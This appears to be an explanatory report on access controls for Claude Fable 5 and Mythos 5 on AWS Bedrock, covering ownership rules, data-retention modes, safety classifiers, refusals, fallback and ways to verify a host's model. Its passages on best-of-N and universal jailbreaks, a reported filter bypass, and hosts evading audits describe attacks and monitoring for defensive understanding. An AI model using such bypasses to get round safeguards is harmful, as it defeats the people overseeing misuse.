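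Most of the evidence that AWS uses the account's country comes from customers' complaints on its question forum, made when customers still requested each model by hand. In *Bedrock Claude Model Access Request Failure*, a customer using the Northern Virginia Region could get models from Amazon and Meta but not Claude. According to the error message, either the offer was not available in the customer's country or it was not meant for that account. In *Amazon Bedrock models access revoked all of a sudden*, a customer lost the Claude and Llama models after several months of use, while Amazon's own models still worked. AWS Support blamed a Russian tax address, which the customer disputed.

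These are unverified accounts from individual users, and AWS may have changed its process since. They suggest that calling a US Region does not get around a country restriction on the account, and that AWS can apply such a restriction after a customer has started using a model. The dispute over the tax address also shows how a customer can lose access if AWS's records are wrong.

A company can get an address in a permitted country by setting up a subsidiary there. In 2024, StratNews Global's *Chinese Firms Access US Chips and AI via Amazon Cloud* quoted an AWS spokesperson as saying that Anthropic's licence prohibited access to Claude in China through Bedrock. Anthropic told the same reporters that subsidiaries of Chinese companies could use Claude if they were in a supported region. At that time, a Shenzhen group could therefore get access through a subsidiary with a real office in Singapore.

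### Who owns the customer

Anthropic ended that exception on 4 September 2025. The new rule, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), bars any organisation that is controlled, through its ownership, from a place where Anthropic's products are not permitted, wherever the organisation operates. This includes companies "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary cannot easily resist. It was also concerned that such companies would train competing models on Claude's answers, a technique known as distillation.

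The 50 per cent figure is one example of control, so the general wording could still cover a company with a 45 per cent Chinese shareholder if that shareholder appoints most of the board. Indirect ownership also complicates the calculation. If a Chinese group owns 60 per cent of a Singapore company, which owns 60 per cent of an Irish one, the group's economic share of the Irish company is 36 per cent, but each stake is a majority. Anthropic does not specify in the announcement which calculation it uses, although the rule would probably cover both companies because the Singapore company controls the Irish one.

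The ownership rule binds Bedrock customers through their contract with Anthropic, the legal seller of Claude on Bedrock. As of June 2026, the terms published by AWS require customers and their users to follow Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy. The terms date from 18 August 2025, about two weeks before the ownership rule, and do not state it. They incorporate the policy by reference, which is probably how the rule applies to Bedrock customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* also reported that the ban covers organisations that use Claude through cloud services.

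Bedrock's ordinary sign-up process does little to reveal a prohibited owner. AWS's July 2026 version of the first-use form has no field for the company's owner, and customers resubmit it only for certain Regions that they have to enable separately. If a Chinese group later bought the customer, the form would not change.

Anthropic's terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including identity checks. However, the clause ties these requests to the Usage Policy, which covers how customers use Claude, and it sets no schedule for reviewing ownership. Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken the regional rules, but on Bedrock it would need AWS to carry out the suspension.

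Names and public records are enough to identify the largest groups. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the rule could affect. The ownership of a small company with private shareholders in two or three countries is much harder to trace, and AWS or Anthropic would have to pay someone to trace it.

Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked at international firms in China, told the news agency AFP that no major US AI company had previously imposed a formal, public ban of this kind. He expected the immediate commercial effect to be modest because many Chinese groups already preferred local models. An Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to the Financial Times.

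The rule applies only to Anthropic's models. AWS also sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock under separate licences, so a company that Anthropic refuses to serve because of who owns it may still be able to use Qwen from the same account.

### The nationality of the person typing

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at a University of California institute that studies global conflict, called the order "not well thought-out" because it also barred Anthropic's Canadian and British staff from research and development, according to *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* in The Straits Times. A nationality rule covers people from allied countries unless the government exempts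 them.

US export rules can apply to people inside the country. If a company in Ohio shows a foreign engineer how to make a controlled component, the engineer can take that knowledge home. The rules therefore treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, known as a deemed export.

This idea has only recently been applied to hosted models. A Bedrock user receives answers, while the weights stay with AWS. In 2024, VOA carried a Reuters report that using advanced AI models through the cloud did not break US rules, which regulated only exports or transfers of goods, software and technology. In a 2026 client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the June order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm warned that a deemed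 export could occur if foreign employees, contractors or affiliates used the model through a company's internal tools.

To enforce such a rule, AWS would need to know the nationality of each end user, and only the business customer can find that out. The customer would have to check a passport or similar document and record the person's nationality against their login. Its application would then have to attach a reliable nationality label to every request, and AWS would have to refuse requests without one. Someone would also need to audit the customer, because a careless company could label everyone a US citizen.

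Bedrock already supports part of this, because staff can sign in through their employer's identity system. The employer could create a group of employees whose citizenship it has checked and allow only that group to use a role that can call Fable 5. AWS would check the role on every request, but it would rely on the employer to decide who belongs in the group.

AWS could avoid relying on the company by collecting identity documents itself. It would then hold passport details for large numbers of people who have no contract with it, including the users of its customers' products. Many would probably refuse to upload a passport to use a chatbot, and their employers would have to offer them another model.

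### One application with staff of several nationalities

An American-owned company in Ohio that makes scheduling software for hospitals might have 300 employees who share an internal assistant built on Fable 5. The assistant would run on a server in Ohio and call Bedrock through a single IAM role.

Ann, a US citizen, and Marc, a Canadian, work in the Ohio office. Sana, an Indian contractor, works from Pune, and Luis, a US citizen, is on a project in Mexico City. All four use the same assistant, and AWS sees the same account, role and server address whoever is asking. The company's billing address and owners are American, and AWS can run the model entirely in the United States.

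Under an order like the one in June, the company would have to block Marc and Sana. Ann could continue, and Luis's nationality would not bar him either, even though he is abroad. A location check would get two of the four wrong, because it would allow Marc and block Luis. For an employee with a US green card or two passports, the company would need to know how the order defined a foreign national.

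The company could divide the assistant's users into two groups with separate roles and send the second group's questions to Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available in June. Its personnel files may already record employees' citizenship, but the assistant cannot use those files until someone connects them to the login system. The company might have to ask the agency that employs Sana about her citizenship.

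This would not cover the assistant's automatic work. Suppose that every night it summarises the day's support tickets, including some written by Marc. Greenberg Traurig warned that a deemed export could also occur when a company's systems automatically send foreign nationals' requests to a controlled model. The company would therefore have to label each ticket by its author or move the whole job to Opus 4.8.

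Anthropic faced this problem with all its customers on the day it received the order. It disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026).

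## Data retention and human review as a condition of access

To call Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, even a company that meets every condition on identity and location must let AWS keep its traffic for up to 30 days and let AWS staff read some of it. Exemptions exist, mostly for large regulated companies. Anthropic sets the retention and review condition for what it calls Covered Models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, these are a large step up in capability and carry a higher risk if someone misuses them. In November 2026, the list consisted of versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos.

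### Why Anthropic wants traffic kept

A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. The filter misses the version that gets through, but a reviewer who reads all the versions together can see that someone is repeatedly asking the same question.

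An extortion campaign can be harder to spot because each step may look like ordinary work. An attacker might ask for a script that lists the files on a server, then for help compressing a large folder, and a week later for a firm letter about an overdue payment. Anthropic says its classifiers can detect data extortion and state-sponsored espionage only across many requests.

Stolen logins are a further reason to retain data. If a thief uses a hospital's credentials, the main clue is a change in the account's behavior, which nobody can notice without a record of its earlier activity. Anthropic reported in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September 2026, that some recent attempts at misuse had involved credentials stolen from its business customers. Anthropic gives no figures in either document for how many attacks it has caught by keeping data,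 so outsiders cannot judge how much the policy adds.

This kind of review happens after the model has answered, so an attacker may have weeks of useful answers before any suspension. Real-time classifiers are used separately to block requests as they arrive.

### Zero operator access before Fable 5

Zero operator access, which keeps AWS staff from reading customers' text, differs from zero data retention, which means AWS stores no copy. A host could offer the first without the second by storing text that only its software can read. AWS offered both to most Bedrock customers.

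As of 3 June 2026, AWS kept only its classifiers' results for abuse checks. It searched these for recurring problems and could share them with developers. AWS could therefore see, for example, that an account had triggered the classifier for violent content 50 times in a day, but it could not check the prompts to see whether the user was writing a crime novel.

AWS had commercial reasons to keep things this way. InfoQ reported that companies' procurement and legal departments had approved Bedrock because prompts stayed inside AWS and model developers never saw them. Storing prompts also creates risks, since they can be stolen and a court can order the host to hand them over.

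AWS loosened its contract terms shortly before it changed its documentation. On 1 June, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a new version of the AWS Service Terms that allowed Bedrock to store prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect violations. The previous version had mentioned only automated detection. On 3 June, AWS's public page on abuse detection still ruled out storage.

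### How the retention modes work

AWS enforces Anthropic's condition through a setting called the data retention mode. As of 23 November 2026, AWS offered four modes, listed here from least to most permissive.

| Mode | What the customer allows |
|---|---|
| `none` | AWS stores nothing and the developer receives nothing |
| `default` | The model's usual policy applies; AWS may store text to detect abuse, and the developer receives nothing |
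| `aws_review` | AWS may store text, and its staff may read it if the developer requires human review; the developer receives nothing |
| `provider_data_share` | Originally, sharing text with the developer; now a legacy mode that AWS treats in the same way as `aws_review` |

A customer can set the mode for a whole account or, on the bedrock-mantle endpoint, for a single project. Accounts and projects start at `inherit`, which means nobody has made a choice at that level. For each request, Bedrock checks the project, then the account, then the model's built-in default, and uses the first value other than `inherit`. AWS calls this value the effective mode.

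Bedrock then compares the effective mode with the model's `allowed_modes`, a list of every mode at or above the minimum for that model. For the Fable models, the list contains `aws_review` and `provider_data_share`. If the effective mode is below the minimum, bedrock-mantle shows the model as unavailable, and bedrock-runtime returns a `ValidationException` error.

A permissive mode does not by itself cause AWS to store anything. Claude Opus 4.8 allows all four modes, including `none`, so AWS keeps nothing from Opus 4.8 even in an account set to `aws_review`. The modes a model allows can change. In June 2026, AWS gave Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose minimum was `default`, which meant that AWS itself kept the data. A customer that cannot accept any storage is safest with `none`, because Bedrock then refuses any request that would require it.

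Customers have to opt in to Fable because an account that nobody has configured falls back to the model's default, which is too low to allow access. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, tested this in *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026). On 5 July, the model appeared as unavailable while the account was set to `inherit`, and it responded once the tester changed the mode.

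The setting also applies to one Region at a time, so a company that changes it in Virginia has to change it again in Frankfurt. Organisations can use a service control policy (SCP) to stop their staff from raising the mode.

### Three requests from one insurer

Suppose an insurer has set its account in the Virginia Region to `none`, and an employee tries to call Fable 5. Her project is set to `inherit`, so Bedrock applies the account's `none` setting. The model requires at least `aws_review`, so Bedrock refuses the request on both endpoints.

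The insurer then creates a project for its fraud team and sets it to `aws_review`, leaving the account at `none`. On bedrock-mantle, Bedrock reads the project's setting first, so Fable 5 runs and AWS keeps the team's prompts and answers. Colleagues whose projects are still at `inherit` continue to get `none`. But if the fraud team sends the same prompt through bedrock-runtime, Bedrock refuses it, because that endpoint has no projects and only the account's `none` applies.

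This matters for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic listed in late November as available only on bedrock-runtime. The insurer cannot open the model to a single project there, so it has to raise the whole account in that Region to `aws_review`. AWS would still store nothing from Opus 4.8, but anyone in the account whose IAM permissions cover the Fable models could then use them, and AWS would store that traffic too. The change would also unblock any model that requires `default`. To limit this access, the insurer could give the fraud team its own AWS account, or raise the mode only in a Region that no other team uses.

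AWS and Anthropic appear to disagree about where Fable 5.2 runs. AWS's November page includes the model in its instructions for opting in accounts or single projects on bedrock-mantle. If those instructions are right, the insurer could use a project after all. It can check by requesting the model's details from bedrock-mantle. Bedrock-runtime customers cannot look up a model's retention requirement this way, because the interface they use to manage their settings does not show it.

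AWS may also store the account's mode in two places. Classmethod's tester set it to `provider_data_share` through Bedrock's general management interface on 9 June, but bedrock-mantle still returned `inherit` on 5 July. If AWS still keeps the two settings separate, the insurer has to set `none` twice in every Region to be sure it covers both endpoints.

### From sharing with Anthropic to review by AWS

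When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June 2026, AWS accepted only the `provider_data_share` mode for them, which gave Anthropic the data for 30 days, with human review. In its launch post, AWS warned customers that if they opted in, their data would leave "AWS's data and security boundary". According to ConductAtlas, AWS added a matching clause to its Service Terms the same day. By opting in, customers instructed AWS to transfer their content and its metadata to Anthropic, which would handle them under its own data-processing contract.

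The arrangement lasted less than three months, and the June suspension made the models unavailable for part of that time. On 5 July, `provider_data_share` was still the only mode in Classmethod's test. The clause on transfers to Anthropic was still in the Service Terms of 20 August, but AWS removed it in the version of 1 September, as ConductAtlas recorded. The same day, AWS launched Fable 5.1 with the new `aws_review` mode, in which Amazon's staff review the data and Anthropic does not receive it. The next day, Classmethod's tester switched an account from the old mode to the new one and called the model (*Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). AWS told customers who had already chosen `provider_data_share` that they did not need to change anything.

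AWS does not appear to have explained the switch. Its launch post for Fable 5.1 describes the new mode without giving a reason, and its *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* had no entry about retention modes as of 31 August. The most likely explanation is customer pressure. On the day of the change, Anthropic acknowledged that many companies, especially in regulated industries, had found it hard to use models that required data retention. Anthropic had also been working with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft on an alternative.

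It is also unclear whether Anthropic ever read any Bedrock customer's prompts. AWS told customers in June that the data would leave its boundary, but according to a late-July copy of Anthropic's support article, data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS. Both could be true if AWS stored the text and Anthropic's reviewers read it there. According to AWS's current documentation, it does not share content with developers "today", but this does not establish whether it did so before September.

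### The objections to sharing and review

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, had pointed out the same contradiction in a Securosis article a day after the launch. His main objection was that customers had paid for a neutral company between themselves and the developers, and AWS had given up this role. If Anthropic could read prompts, it became a sub-processor, a company that handles a customer's data on behalf of the customer's supplier. Customers would have to amend contracts, update their lists of sub-processors and recheck that they had a legal basis for each use. The September change removed most of this problem on Bedrock, because AWS reviews the data itself.

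Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, a US law under which American authorities can demand data that US companies hold, even abroad. He thought Anthropic's work with the US government made this more pressing. But AWS is a US company too, so moving the review to AWS does little for a European customer with this concern. Whether prompts are stored probably matters more than which company reviews them. Before June, authorities who demanded last week's prompts would have got nothing for most models, and for Fable they can now get up to 30 days of text.

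American privacy law requires health organisations to sign a contract called a business associate agreement before another company handles their patient records. InfoQ quoted a Reddit user who had such an agreement with AWS and asked whether Anthropic would offer one for Bedrock. A German user called the sharing requirement a "deal breaker". These anonymous comments indicate the kind of obstacle customers met, but not how many met it. Now that AWS does the review, the health customer's existing agreement may be enough, although the customer's lawyers would need to check that it allows AWS staff to read patient data.

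Farris also criticized how AWS introduced the feature. AWS gave security teams no warning, and anyone with a suitable key could change the mode for a whole account with a single call. At launch, AWS published instructions for turning data sharing on, but its guidance on blocking it came later. Farris found that AWS's logging documentation for bedrock-mantle did not list the account-wide change among the recorded events. A careless change has been less harmful since September, because the data stays with AWS, but customers still have to watch for it.

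Anthropic has responded to the privacy objections by saying that it keeps data only to detect misuse and has never trained models on business customers' data without explicit permission. On its own service, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

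On Bedrock, those safeguards depend on AWS. According to AWS, as of 4 November, automated systems check all retained Fable traffic after the fact, and staff may read what classifiers flag. AWS's retention page is less restrictive and allows review "on any request". Neither page explains who the reviewers are or whether customers can find out what they have read. Anthropic requires retention for at least 30 days, while AWS says it keeps data for up to 30 days. Both descriptions are accurate only if AWS keeps the data for exactly 30 days.

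Keeping retained data with the host also makes it harder for Anthropic to compare requests across accounts, as it wanted to do. Anthropic now tells customers that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS and data retained through Google Cloud stays with Google. If an attacker split a campaign between the two, each company would hold only part of the evidence, and nobody would see the whole pattern unless the hosts shared their findings with each other or with Anthropic.

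### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September for customers that want monitoring without handing over their data. It designed the programme with more than 100 companies, including the largest US banks. Under EFS, the customer keeps its prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, such as an AWS bucket, encrypted with keys it controls. Automated systems check a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. They send warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

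Banks and law firms had asked for this last step because only certain people may see some of their information, such as privileged legal documents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief, supporting the design. Customers can choose each part separately. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

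EFS should work best against thieves and dishonest employees, because the company that receives the warning has a reason to act on it. It offers less protection if the company itself is misusing the model. Anthropic does not explain in the announcement what would happen if a customer ignored a warning or deleted its records. Anthropic could refuse companies it does not trust, which may be why EFS is limited to eligible customers. The published material does not include Anthropic's eligibility criteria, and it is not clear whether AWS or Anthropic will run the automated checks on Bedrock.

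The storage feature was not ready in September, so AWS and Anthropic gave eligible customers a temporary exemption. These customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal applications. Some companies that build products on Claude can extend the exemption to their own eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

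AWS and the model's developer jointly grant exemptions, each covering one account and one model. In October, AWS told customers that Anthropic managed eligibility for Claude and referred them to their Anthropic representative. By late November, it linked eligibility to EFS and referred customers to AWS instead.

AWS implements the exemption through the same retention modes, adding `none` to the model's `allowed_modes` for the approved account. A bank whose account is set to `none` can then call Fable 5, and AWS stores nothing. When the exemption ends on 31 December 2026, AWS plans to retain all of these customers' Fable traffic for up to 30 days. It will presumably remove `none` from the list, so Bedrock might refuse requests from 1 January if a bank has not changed its setting.

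### Flagged traffic only for OpenAI's models

AWS keeps much less data from OpenAI's models. As of early November, it stored only traffic that a classifier had flagged, kept it for up to 30 days, and used it for automated abuse detection. AWS's abuse-detection page does not mention human review for these models. The rule covers all of OpenAI's models on Bedrock except its four open-weight ones, and eligible customers can ask AWS to store nothing. The Stack reported that in August OpenAI had also introduced a policy similar to EFS.

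Suppose a company sends 10,000 requests in a month and the classifier flags 20. AWS would store 20 exchanges if the company used one of these OpenAI models, and all 10,000 if it used Fable 5. The OpenAI rule exposes far less of an ordinary customer's work, and it would still catch someone who repeatedly sent obviously harmful prompts. But if an attacker broke an extortion campaign into steps that each looked harmless, the classifier might flag none of them, and AWS would have no stored exchanges to review.

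## Filtering the requests of permitted customers

Classifiers can still refuse individual requests from a customer that has been admitted to Fable 5 and has accepted data retention. They check each request as it arrives and can stop the answer while the customer is waiting. The classifiers are also what makes Fable different from Mythos.

### One model sold as two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. At launch, Anthropic applied a full set of classifiers to Fable 5 and lifted some of them for Mythos 5. According to a footnote in the launch post, the two models differ in their safeguards, which is why Anthropic gave them different names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions describes two configurations with "identical model weights".

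Anthropic can lift the safeguards one subject at a time. The first Mythos 5 customers got the model without the cybersecurity blocks. For biology researchers, Anthropic planned a version without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the cybersecurity blocks still in place. So AWS was simplifying when it described Mythos 5 at launch as the model without its safety classifiers.

The restriction on Fable lies mostly in the software that serves the model, so Anthropic can change it quickly by retraining a small classifier instead of the model. It also means that AWS's working copy of Fable 5 is a working copy of Mythos 5, and anyone who stole it could run it without the classifiers. A stolen copy would keep the training that Anthropic gave the model to decline some dangerous requests, but both products have that training.

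Benchmark scores give a rough idea of how much the filters reduce performance. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores of 60.9 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8 per cent for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks. When Fable's run triggered a classifier, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 took over cybersecurity tasks and Claude Opus 5 took over biology tasks. These substitutions probably explain much of the gap.

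### From request to refusal

Suppose an engineer at a water company asks Fable 5 on Bedrock for code proving that a flaw in the company's billing server can be exploited. She wants to persuade her manager to pay for a repair, but an attacker could send the same request.

A classifier checks requests for signs of a prohibited task. Anthropic trains it to distinguish prohibited requests from permitted ones using a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the biology rules with advice from experts, produced training examples from them, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests.

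Checking on Opus 5 has two stages, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On every request, a probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, and passes anything suspicious to a second stage. Such a probe has to run alongside the model, so on Bedrock it would have to be part of AWS's engine. It is unclear whether Fable uses the same design.

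The classifiers can act before the model has written anything, or partway through an answer if the output starts to look harmful. In the second case, the engineer's program may already have received several lines of code, which Anthropic tells customers to treat as incomplete and discard.

The program then receives a response with HTTP status 200, the code for success, but the response also contains the field `stop_reason: "refusal"` and usually a category. As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* listed five categories, with different rules on charging for a request blocked before any output.

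| Category | What triggers it | Charged if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Possible help with malware or exploits | No |
| `bio` | Possible help with biological harm | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Possible help in developing competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other breaches of the usage policy | No |

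Anthropic charges for three of these to discourage large-scale testing of its filters, and chose them because it measured few mistaken blocks there. It applies these rules on every platform. In June 2026, however, AWS wrote in *Claude Fable 5* that customers would not pay for requests blocked before the model began to answer. Anthropic dates its measurements to September, so the rule probably changed after AWS wrote its page.

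A program also has to recognise two other kinds of refusal. Anthropic returns an error with status 400 if the input fails a validation check, and the model itself may decline in ordinary text. Only a classifier's block produces the `refusal` marker.

### Passing the request to a weaker model

On Anthropic's own API, the engineer might hardly notice the block. If her company has turned on server-side fallback, Anthropic sends the refused request to Opus 4.8 within the same call, and she receives its answer with a record of the switch. Fable 5's biology requests also went to Opus 4.8 at launch, but by August they went to Opus 5.

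Bedrock did not support server-side fallback as of late November, according to Anthropic. If a request includes the header for this feature, an instruction sent along with the text, Bedrock returns a status 400 error (Anthropic's *Fallback credit*). The engineer's program therefore receives only the refusal, unless her company has written its own retry code.

As Fable 5 returned to Bedrock, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the model "automatically falls back to Opus 4.8" when the guardrails are triggered. AWS customers therefore had reason to expect this fallback on Bedrock, but the description fits Anthropic's own products better.

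The company can retry the request in two ways. Anthropic's software kit includes a component, usable on any platform, that detects refusals and resends the request to a list of models the customer chooses. Alternatively, the company's programmers can check each response for the refusal marker, resend the request to Opus 4.8 and continue the conversation there. If they return to Fable for the next question, the classifier will probably block that too, because the conversation still contains the earlier request.

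A retry on Bedrock is a separate call, so the program's role needs permission to use Opus 4.8 as well as Fable. If a policy approved only Fable, the retry would fail with an access error. The company also has to decide which model should handle each category of refused request, because Anthropic recommends a model only to customers using server-side fallback.

The second call can also cost more. Customers who repeatedly send a long conversation can have it stored in a cache and pay less to reuse it, but each model has its own cache, so the second model can't reuse what the first one stored. AWS lets customers recover the extra cost with a credit. The refusal can include a token, which the customer's program attaches to the retry to claim the credit.

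Refusals are easy to miss in operation because they return HTTP status 200, so monitoring that counts errors does not register them. An agent, a program that carries out a long task by calling the model many times, may also start helper programs that need their own retry rules. A company that tested only its main chat window could find that an overnight job had stopped on an empty answer.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 does not weaken the restriction, because the engineer, like every Bedrock customer, can call that model directly.

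### The safety margin

A classifier cannot perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this buffer the safety margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose customers send 100,000 requests about computer security in a day, and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and Anthropic chooses the score at which to block.

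| Setting (invented figures) | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 70 | 30 | 200 |
| Wide margin | 98 | 2 | 3,000 |
| Wide margin, better classifier | 98 | 2 | 1,200 |

The wide margin blocks 28 more harmful requests than the narrow one, but also 2,800 more harmless ones, or 100 for each additional harmful request. With the wide margin, only about 3 per cent of blocked requests are harmful. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the 28 requests could do and how much false blocks harm customers. A customer who gets a good answer from Opus 4.8 loses little, but a Bedrock customer without a retry gets no answer.

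The last row shows a different kind of change, in which a classifier learns to recognise more harmless requests and so can reduce false blocks without missing more attacks. Anthropic says it has been improving its classifiers in this way. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, including both correct and mistaken blocks. In August, Anthropic reported that retraining its biology classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

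Anthropic can also reduce blocks by changing what it forbids. In September, it told Claude Code users to expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters than from Fable 5's previous ones. Part of the reduction came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The 60 per cent therefore reflects both better accuracy and a looser rule, and Anthropic does not give separate figures. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 has a wider margin because it is better at cybersecurity, and its filters are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

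### The classifier added in June 2026

Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's filters, and their report led to the export controls. Anthropic then trained another classifier in June. It says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in a small share of the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

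The claim covers one technique, which Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier, so it is little evidence of how the filter would handle a technique that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic also doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how it chose them. If 1 attempt in 100 got through at random, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance could be much lower or higher. This risk from repetition is one reason Anthropic wants to keep traffic and look for repeated attempts.

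The new filter has some outside support. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, which is weaker evidence than published test results would be.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not estimate how much more often. A programmer who asks why her own code crashes when it receives a long file name could now be refused, because such crashes are often security flaws.

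Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, and in one case to show how to exploit one. Two months after blocking this behaviour in June, Anthropic let the successor model, Fable 5.1, search source code for vulnerabilities but kept its block on exploits. The June change therefore looks partly temporary. Which requests are permitted is a policy choice that can change within weeks, and a host has to keep up with those changes.

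### How bypasses differ

Anthropic expects people to find jailbreaks, or ways around its filters, and sorts them by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak lets through a request that falls within the safety margin and is very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak lets the user work with the model as if it had no safeguards.

Before launch, Anthropic offered outside researchers rewards for finding jailbreaks, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. An external partner tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic had still reported no universal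 jailbreak by the end of June, and in September it reported no critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1.

The companies that run these models have also had no shared way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A bypass that reproduces what weaker models already do would score low on added capability, even if it worked every time. A host could use such a scale to decide whether to wait for a new classifier or stop serving the model.

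### Bedrock Guardrails

A bank could use Guardrails, the filters that Bedrock customers configure themselves, to stop its chatbot from giving investment advice, mask account numbers in its answers and block insults. When a guardrail blocks something, the user sees a message the bank wrote.

The bank decides whether to apply these filters, what they cover and how strict they are, and it can loosen or delete them without asking Anthropic. If it applies a guardrail, a request to Fable has to pass both the guardrail and Anthropic's classifiers. Guardrails also work with other developers' models, including open-weight ones that have no classifiers of their own.

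The bank's administrators can require staff to use a specific guardrail by setting an IAM policy that denies any call made without it. But they can remove that policy at any time.

Mythos 5 runs only on bedrock-mantle, which did not support guardrails directly as of August. A bank using the model could still send text to the guardrail service separately, before and after calling the model, but the bank's own software would have to act on the results.

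### Checking which model and filters a host runs

Because AWS alone operates Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic cannot log in to confirm that AWS has installed the agreed classifier, and regulators and customers know even less. The response names the model that answered, but the serving software writes that name, so it cannot prove which weights were used.

A host could depart from its agreement without meaning harm. Its engineers might compress a model to save money, leave an old filter running in one Region or send some requests to the wrong version of the model.

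#### Statistical tests of the model

Researchers first approached this as a problem for customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial services with answers from a trusted copy of the same model. Models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of one model can answer the same prompt differently. The researchers therefore collected several answers to each prompt from both sources and tested whether the two sets could have come from the same model.

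Their test measures how similar the answers are, using a score for the similarity of two pieces of text. In simplified form:

difference = (average similarity among the host's answers) + (average similarity among the trusted answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If the models are the same, answers from different sources should resemble each other as much as answers from one source, and the result should be close to zero. With about 10 answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate across the kinds of alteration tried was about 77 per cent. The test indicated that 11 of 31 services running four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 differed from the weights Meta had published. Compression or a changed setting can cause such a difference, so it does not establish that a provider cheated.

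Meta publishes Llama's weights, so anyone can make the trusted copy, but only Anthropic and its hosts have Claude's weights. Anthropic could still run the test by opening ordinary AWS accounts, calling Fable on Bedrock and comparing the answers with those from its own service. A regulator would need Anthropic to provide reference answers.

Cai, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how well tests detect a host that tries to hide its substitution of one model for another. The host could send only some requests to a cheaper model, for example, or recognise test questions and answer those with the right model. They found that tests using only the text of the answers had difficulty detecting subtle or adaptive substitution. Tests using the probabilities that the model assigned to each word worked better, but many services do not reveal these.

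#### Statistical tests of the filters

Most requests never trigger a classifier, so comparing answers to ordinary requests reveals little about it. An auditor would need a set of borderline prompts, kept secret from the host, and a record of how often the agreed classifier blocks them.

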